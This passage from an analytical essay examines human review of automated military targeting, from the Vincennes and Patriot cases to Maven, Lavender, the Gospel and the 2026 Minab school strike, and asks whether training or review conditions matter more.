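The crew misread or overlooked accurate data, but they did not reject a correct recommendation from Aegis, because Aegis had not made one. This complicates Kahn and colleagues' account of the accident as a case where bias against automation caused harm. The crew also relied too much on the F-14 code, which appeared only briefly and which the ship's main radar system never picked up. The operator had set the IFF equipment to listen for replies from around Bandar Abbas, and that setting did not follow the airliner as it moved away, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

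An operator who knew about this quirk could have asked whether the code belonged to the approaching aircraft. General data literacy might have prompted the question, but answering it took detailed knowledge of the equipment.

#### A number nobody checked

The altitude error was simpler, because the operator who reported that the aircraft was descending had a display in front of him that showed it climbing. A medical team suggested that this might be explained by "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure what is happening may reject information that does not fit. Three other crew members also thought the aircraft was descending, but investigators could not establish that they had concluded this independently.

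The officer advising the captain on air threats accepted the report without looking at his own console. He later said that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and had "no reason to doubt them". The captain was occupied with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and the large screens he used could not show changes in altitude.

Reading an altitude requires no knowledge of statistics, and the investigation rated the ship's training as satisfactory. The crew seem to have needed a procedure for confirming reports more than further training. Crowe recommended that a senior air-warfare officer confirm any important report, particularly one that changes the situation just before the captain fires. Part of that safeguard was missing because the captain had moved his best air-warfare officer to a new position and left the usual coordinator's job to an inexperienced person who had qualified only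 through on-the-job training.

Crowe also wanted displays to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Navy planned to modify its displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### Another Aegis cruiser, 36 years later

On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Nobody suffered a major injury. The crew were under strain because the strike group had launched its first attack on Houthi forces in Yemen hours earlier and the Houthis had responded with drones and missiles, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports.

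The ship's IFF had been failing for weeks, and the strike group had done little about it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch then changed while the jets were returning to their carrier, and that the new operators did not know about the fault. An excellent course on the limits of IFF might have led them to ask about its condition, but in a good handover the previous watch would have told them even if they didn't ask.

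The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, poor cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup" on board as causes. The cruiser and the carrier had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. Crews who rarely work together have fewer chances to learn what each other's aircraft normally look like on a screen, and a classroom course cannot teach this local knowledge.

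Investigators judged that the commanding officer's decision to fire was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information available, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). In 1988, Crowe found that the captain of the Vincennes had acted reasonably.

### Explanations made afterwards

These accidents are good evidence that teaching people how a particular system fails can matter, if procedures and equipment let them use what they have learned. They don't show how much difference the training makes, because investigators study the crews who fired at the wrong aircraft, not the many who didn't. The United States sent up to 40 Patriot fire units to the 2003 war, and many of their crews had presumably trained in much the same way, yet Patriot shot down only two friendly aircraft.

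Official explanations also change. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first told the public the Iranian airliner had been diving and was outside its air corridor. The investigation found that it was climbing inside the corridor. Senior officers with the same data disagreed about how much the false report of a descent had mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive by itself, because the aircraft would have remained a possible threat anyway.

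Hawley's account is less easily dismissed as hindsight because he had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in a paper he wrote in 1992. A specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. But this story comes from Hawley himself, and the Army Research Laboratory did not publish a version of the paper until 2005. He claims only that his field can predict the kinds of errors people will make, not when or how often.

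Patriot and Aegis also differ from the machine-learning software that marks vehicles in drone images. People wrote the criteria by which Patriot classified a descending Tornado as a missile, so an instructor could look them up and build an exercise around aircraft that meet them. The accidents support teaching crews how their own system fails, but this will be harder with machine-learning models because instructors have no such list of criteria for them.

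Other lessons apply however the software works. A drone analyst can also count the same evidence twice, misunderstand a setting, or start a shift without hearing about a fault. Some remedies do not require better judgement from the operator. After the Tornado's loss, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that a cockpit warning light come on for every kind of IFF failure. Either measure might have saved the Tornado, even with the same Patriot crew and training.

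## Reports from current operations: what trained people are able to check

The machine-learning systems that American and Israeli forces have used in recent wars have no written criteria like Patriot's, so oversight depends more on what reviewers can see and how long they have to look. Most of the public evidence comes from exercises, leaks and anonymous officials.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

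The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture that commanders use to choose targets and run operations, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026, with reporting by Bloomberg). The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Department of Defense launched in 2017 to find objects in drone footage that analysts had no time to watch.

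The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was one of its first large users. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study, reports that about 20 people in the corps could do targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 in the Iraq War. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), an Army War College monograph, cites that study but says only that the work had once needed "significantly more people". The comparison is rough because the wars, the targets and the duties of the two staffs differed.

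The figure measures how many targets the staff can handle, not how well they check them. If 20 people handle as many targets as 2,000 did, each handles 100 times as many. That need not make the checking worse if the software has taken over the slow work of gathering and sorting information. But according to Probasco, the corps also set itself a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds.

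In *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, a Bloomberg report, Manson (2024) cites a soldier who said he could approve about 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of one every two minutes. Manson also reports that soldiers in the corps recognised a tank correctly about 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and less than 30% in snow. If those figures are right, a soldier who examined the image properly could correct many of the software's mistakes, but approving its marks at top speed would lose some of that advantage, especially in snow.

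These reviewers can at least check the model's labels. As Pfaff points out, when a model labels an object a tank, an operator can look at the sensor data. *What Must a Soldier Still Know?* (Reid, 2026), an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes the corps using Maven to process imagery, rank threats and pass "validated targets" to the people who fire, but does not explain what validation involves. The corps has practised with Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, but it has not published how many hours of training each reviewer gets or how often reviewers reject wrong marks.

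### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel has used at least two such systems in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to strike, and Lavender processes information about people. Accounts of Lavender contradict one another on nearly every point that matters for oversight.

For *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, Abraham (2024) interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 of them. The army approved wide use of the lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, and handled dozens a day. The officers said nobody required them to examine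 the raw intelligence.

This kind of check can catch only one sort of error. If a militant's phone now belongs to his sister, the officer may notice a woman's voice, but if it belongs to his brother, the check will not catch the error. For male targets, the officer's d′ for telling militants from non-militants would be zero, however much he knew about machine learning.

At 20 seconds each, reviewing 60 names would take 20 minutes of a working day. The number of names alone does not explain why the reviews were so short, though the officers surely had other duties. According to this account, orders and expectations about the purpose of a review limited it as much as workload did.

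A source who had worked with the army's data scientists told Abraham that the term "Hamas operative" was used loosely in the training data, which included civil defence workers. A data-literate person should notice this, as the source did, but by this account the problem did not stop the army from using the system.

The Israeli military denies the central claims. It told Abraham and the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

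Both accounts could be partly true, because a directive can require an independent examination that busy officers skip. Accounts from six officers cannot establish how long the average review took across an army, and the military has not published the records that could settle it. The 90% figure is also hard to interpret, because the sample tested whether people had links to Hamas, which is a broader question than whether the army could lawfully attack them. Even by that test, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names would be wrong if the figure held for all of them.

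Less is public about how people review the Gospel's output. *'The Gospel'*, a Guardian report (Davies, McKernan and Sabbagh, 2023), quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, who said that a targeting machine had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, compared with 50 per year previously. It also quotes an Israeli statement that the aim was a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. That aim is risky because a complete match could mean either that the machine is always right or that the person always agrees with it. A match would be informative only if the person made the identification before seeing the recommendation, and Israel has not made clear whether that happens.

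### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, 2026). The Pentagon's inquiry is the most important official investigation so far into a strike in which Maven played a part, but the department had not released it by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The account below comes mainly from officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

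#### How the school became a target

The error began in a database, years before anyone used Maven on it. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), also Bloomberg's reporting, and its later article on the kill chain give this sequence:

1. American intelligence recorded the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The record sat in MIDB, the official targeting database, which dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in updates.
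2. By 2017, new walls and entrances separated the school from the military compound. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.
3. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and wrote a remark in a digital tool that had no link to MIDB. Others reviewed the building several times in later years, and nobody corrected the record.
4. Before the war, US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, put the uncorrected record into Maven with other potential targets. The site came out among the recommended targets for the first day.
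5. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including the school.

Maven appears to have passed on an old human classification of a school as a naval base. The reporting does not suggest that a model misidentified the school in an image. Asking how old the record was and whether anyone had checked since could have exposed the mistake, and the most basic data literacy course teaches people to ask this.

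Some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and thought it would flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to officials involved in the inquiry. It is unclear why they thought so. Like Skitka's students, they made an omission error. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

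#### Who could have caught it

American doctrine gives analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders a part in checking a target. If all of them worked from the same MIDB record, their approvals were not independent checks. It is not public which of them looked at a recent image of Minab, or what training any of them had.

Staff once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how they fitted an operation's aims. With Maven, they did much of this in minutes. Centcom vetted targets before the war, but the inquiry has raised the question of whether commanders fully followed the procedures. In this kind of vetting, officials review new imagery and disagreements about what a site is. It is optional under the doctrine, but a former senior intelligence official said skipping it for the opening day of a campaign was "unthinkable".

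Secretary Hegseth had dismantled most of the units that assess civilian harm, which serve as a further check, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The team did not review the school. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. A review might still have missed the error, since several people had already looked at the building without correcting the record.

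These officials may have reasons to stress the staffing cuts or the software, as Palantir has reasons to stress the data. But the accounts agree that the record was wrong, and satellite images anyone could buy showed the error.

#### The inquiries

By 11 March, a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the school strike (Human Rights Watch, *Iran*, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to investigate. The general submitted the findings in April. Lawmakers again demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). More than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked in March what part Maven played in identifying the target, and the Pentagon had not publicly answered by late September (Vedomosti, *Bloomberg*, 2026).

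In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the strike was a war crime. According to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, the mission found that the United States had not sufficiently verified the intelligence it relied on, which placed a senior Iranian commander at the site. The mission called the American conduct reckless. The White House and State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. If the mission is right about the intelligence, reviewers had to verify both whether the commander was there and what the building was used for, and a current image could have settled only the building's use.

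*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that Cooper has said humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision at Minab too. Nobody has produced evidence to the contrary, but a person with final authority can still approve a strike on a school in good faith if the record they rely on is outdated.

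The military also passed up a chance to learn from the error quickly. After a notable strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always reviews all relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that nobody had ordered this review by early July. Centcom had also limited access to the inquiry's interviews to a handful of officers while it was still striking Iran. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace the review and that the two could not run at the same time. Whatever the legal reasons for the restriction, it prevented instructors from using the interviews to show the next shift what had gone wrong.

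### What is public, system by system

In the table, "not public" marks details that neither the armed forces nor the reporting described above has disclosed.

| | 18th Airborne Corps | Centcom in Iran | Lavender | Gospel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed outputs | A targeting staff of about 20 | Analysts, lawyers and commanders under doctrine; who approved Minab is not public | Intelligence officers | Intelligence staff |
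| Their training | Repeated exercises; content and results not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Independent information | Sensor images | Current satellite images existed; who opened them is not public | Very little, by the officers' account; an independent examination, by Israel's | Not public |
| Number of cases | Goal of 1,000 decisions an hour | Over 1,000 targets struck in a day; number per reviewer not public | Up to 37,000 people marked; dozens a day for one officer | 100 targets a day in 2021 |
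| Record of errors | Some figures for recognising tanks | Unreleased inquiry | One sample, about 90% right by the officers' account | Not public |

The gaps in the training row make it impossible to tell from any of these operations whether better-trained reviewers caught more errors. That comparison would require a full account of the reviewers' courses and the number of wrong recommendations each reviewer saw and rejected.

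### How far the minutes go

None of these forces has published enough data to calculate how much time its reviewers actually had, but assumed figures can still show how time and training interact.

If a system nominates 300 targets in a 12-hour shift and four people review them, they have 48 hours between them, or 9.6 minutes per target. That assumes they spend no time on meals, briefings or waiting for images to load. If two people have to look at each target, each reviewer has 4.8 minutes per target.

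Now suppose a proper check takes 30 minutes, because the reviewer has to find a recent image, compare it with the record and look for signs of civilian use. Four people can check 96 targets this way in a shift, about a third of the list. Suppose also that 15 of the 300 targets are wrong, and that proper checks catch 80% of the errors among the targets reviewed.

| Arrangement | Wrong targets properly checked | Caught | Missed |
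|---|---|---|---|
| Four reviewers who pick targets at random | 4.8 | 3.8 | 11.2 |
| Four reviewers who pick the likeliest errors | 10 (assumed) | 8 | 7 |
| Eight reviewers who pick at random | 9.6 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| Thirteen reviewers who check everything | 15 | 12 | 3 |

The reviewers in the second row know where errors are most common. They might start with sites near towns whose newest image is seven years old. In this example, their knowledge helps slightly more than doubling the staff would, so education can matter a great deal even under pressure. But it helps by guiding which targets reviewers check, and they still need time to check them. If a commander orders all 300 targets approved within the hour, the four reviewers have 48 seconds for each and could complete only eight proper checks, even if they skipped the rest.

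### Better users or better conditions

People who favour education as the remedy can point to Minab, where some staff misunderstood what Maven did. An instructor could have corrected them in one sentence without delaying the operation. A reviewer who knew that Maven did not check the age of its records would have had a reason to look at a recent image, and in this case a few minutes with one might have been enough. Reid argues that leaders should ask whether soldiers understand the tasks, assumptions and decisions that AI handles for them, not just whether their units use it.

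Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, argues that speed and automation bias lead the people supervising a system to approve its outputs without properly checking them. It sees the main faults as design problems that mostly cannot be changed once a system is in service, so it wants proof of robustness and human oversight before the government awards a contract. Suppliers would also have to document the training data and known failures, which would give instructors something specific to teach.

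The group's best-known demand is weaker. It would set a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills. Five seconds might let an operator stop an obvious mistake, but it is a quarter of the time that Abraham's source spent on each name, and it would probably not be enough to find an error like the one at Minab, which had existed for years.

The case of the 2019 analyst is the hardest to reconcile with the view that education should come first. The analyst looked at the right site, saw that it had changed and wrote that down. The note never reached the targeting database because the tool was not connected to it. More training could hardly have helped, except by teaching the analyst to pursue the correction through another office.

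*War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a Finnish doctoral dissertation by a former naval officer, argues that data, not algorithms, are the main constraint on military AI. Among other things, it recommends giving operators ways to send corrections back into the system. At Minab, that might have helped more than another reviewer. Operators would need these channels long before a war, because updating target data can take a long time. When the Pentagon began updating several thousand outdated targets in North Korea in 2017, it needed more than a year to update the critical information.

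In the monograph, Pfaff argues that systems like Maven not only speed up a staff's work but also take over much of the sorting and linking of information, leaving people to interpret the result. Pfaff concludes that armed forces should judge the whole arrangement of people, software and data by how well it fits the situation, and proposes measuring whether it makes the battlefield easier to understand, helps people form plausible explanations, and improves through feedback. Users would still need education because they must understand how the arrangement produces knowledge.

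People who no longer compile target information themselves may not know what went into it. An analyst who builds a target file by hand has to open the image and will probably see its date, but a reviewer who receives a finished recommendation sees the date only if the designers display it or the reviewer looks for it.

Pfaff warns that when staff have to judge plans and predictions of enemy intent, they tend to fall back on their own experience, which can reinforce their biases. Even hindsight may not show whether a plan was sound, since a failed plan may still have been the best one available. Giving staff plenty of time to review these outputs may do little to help them judge better.

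Since the strike, Palantir has added features to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. The Pentagon has also started an effort to have AI agents run automated checks. Some targeting experts suggest comparing targets with public maps, which would bring in information from outside the military database. But staff who wrongly expected Maven to catch stale records now have some reason to expect it, and may check for them less often themselves. The number of errors the new features miss is not public.

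### Skills to keep

Reviewers also need to be able to do the work they review. Reid wants commanders to draw a "competence line" separating tasks for machines, tasks that people and machines share, and tasks that soldiers must be able to do unaided. Units would then train and test soldiers accordingly, so that the units can keep fighting when systems fail and still have people who can recognise a flawed output.

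Medicine offers some evidence that such skills can fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before they started using AI. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for soldiers who use Maven.

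For targeting, the line might sensibly be drawn at being able to determine from raw imagery what a building is and when it last changed. An officer could practise this on 20 sites a month with Maven switched off. This would maintain the skill and show how often the officer was right. Adding Maven's answers afterwards would also test how well the officer judges them.

If Maven stopped working, the 18th Airborne Corps's 20 people could not do by hand what 2,000 once did, however skilled they were. They would have to strike fewer targets or check them less. Some of them may have learned targeting before Maven arrived, but their successors will have experience of targeting without it only if the Army deliberately provides it.

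### Someone to ask, and a record to learn from

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a Georgetown report, proposes that military organisations appoint Responsible AI officers and keep records of incidents involving AI. Such an officer at Centcom might have learned that some staff expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence, asked Palantir whether it did, and told everyone the answer. The officer would need enough authority to delay a target list. Otherwise, planners could leave the officer out, as they could Centcom's last civilian-harm specialist.

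Incident records would help most if they also covered a sample of ordinary reviews, because investigations of bad strikes, such as the Patriot investigations, show how people failed but not how often. To estimate discernment, an armed force would need to log, for each review in the sample, what the system recommended, what the reviewer looked at, how long the review took, what the reviewer decided and what the target turned out to be.

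Much of this would be easy to collect, because software can record the time and the screens a reviewer opened. The last item is harder. Researchers could collect the names of the dead at Minab, and the military knew within a week that it had hit a school. But a wrong strike on an isolated house may never be recorded as an error, and a target that a reviewer wrongly rejected may never be checked again. Reviewers who know that a log could end their careers may also write it defensively, so the people who use it for training would probably have to keep it from those who decide on punishment.
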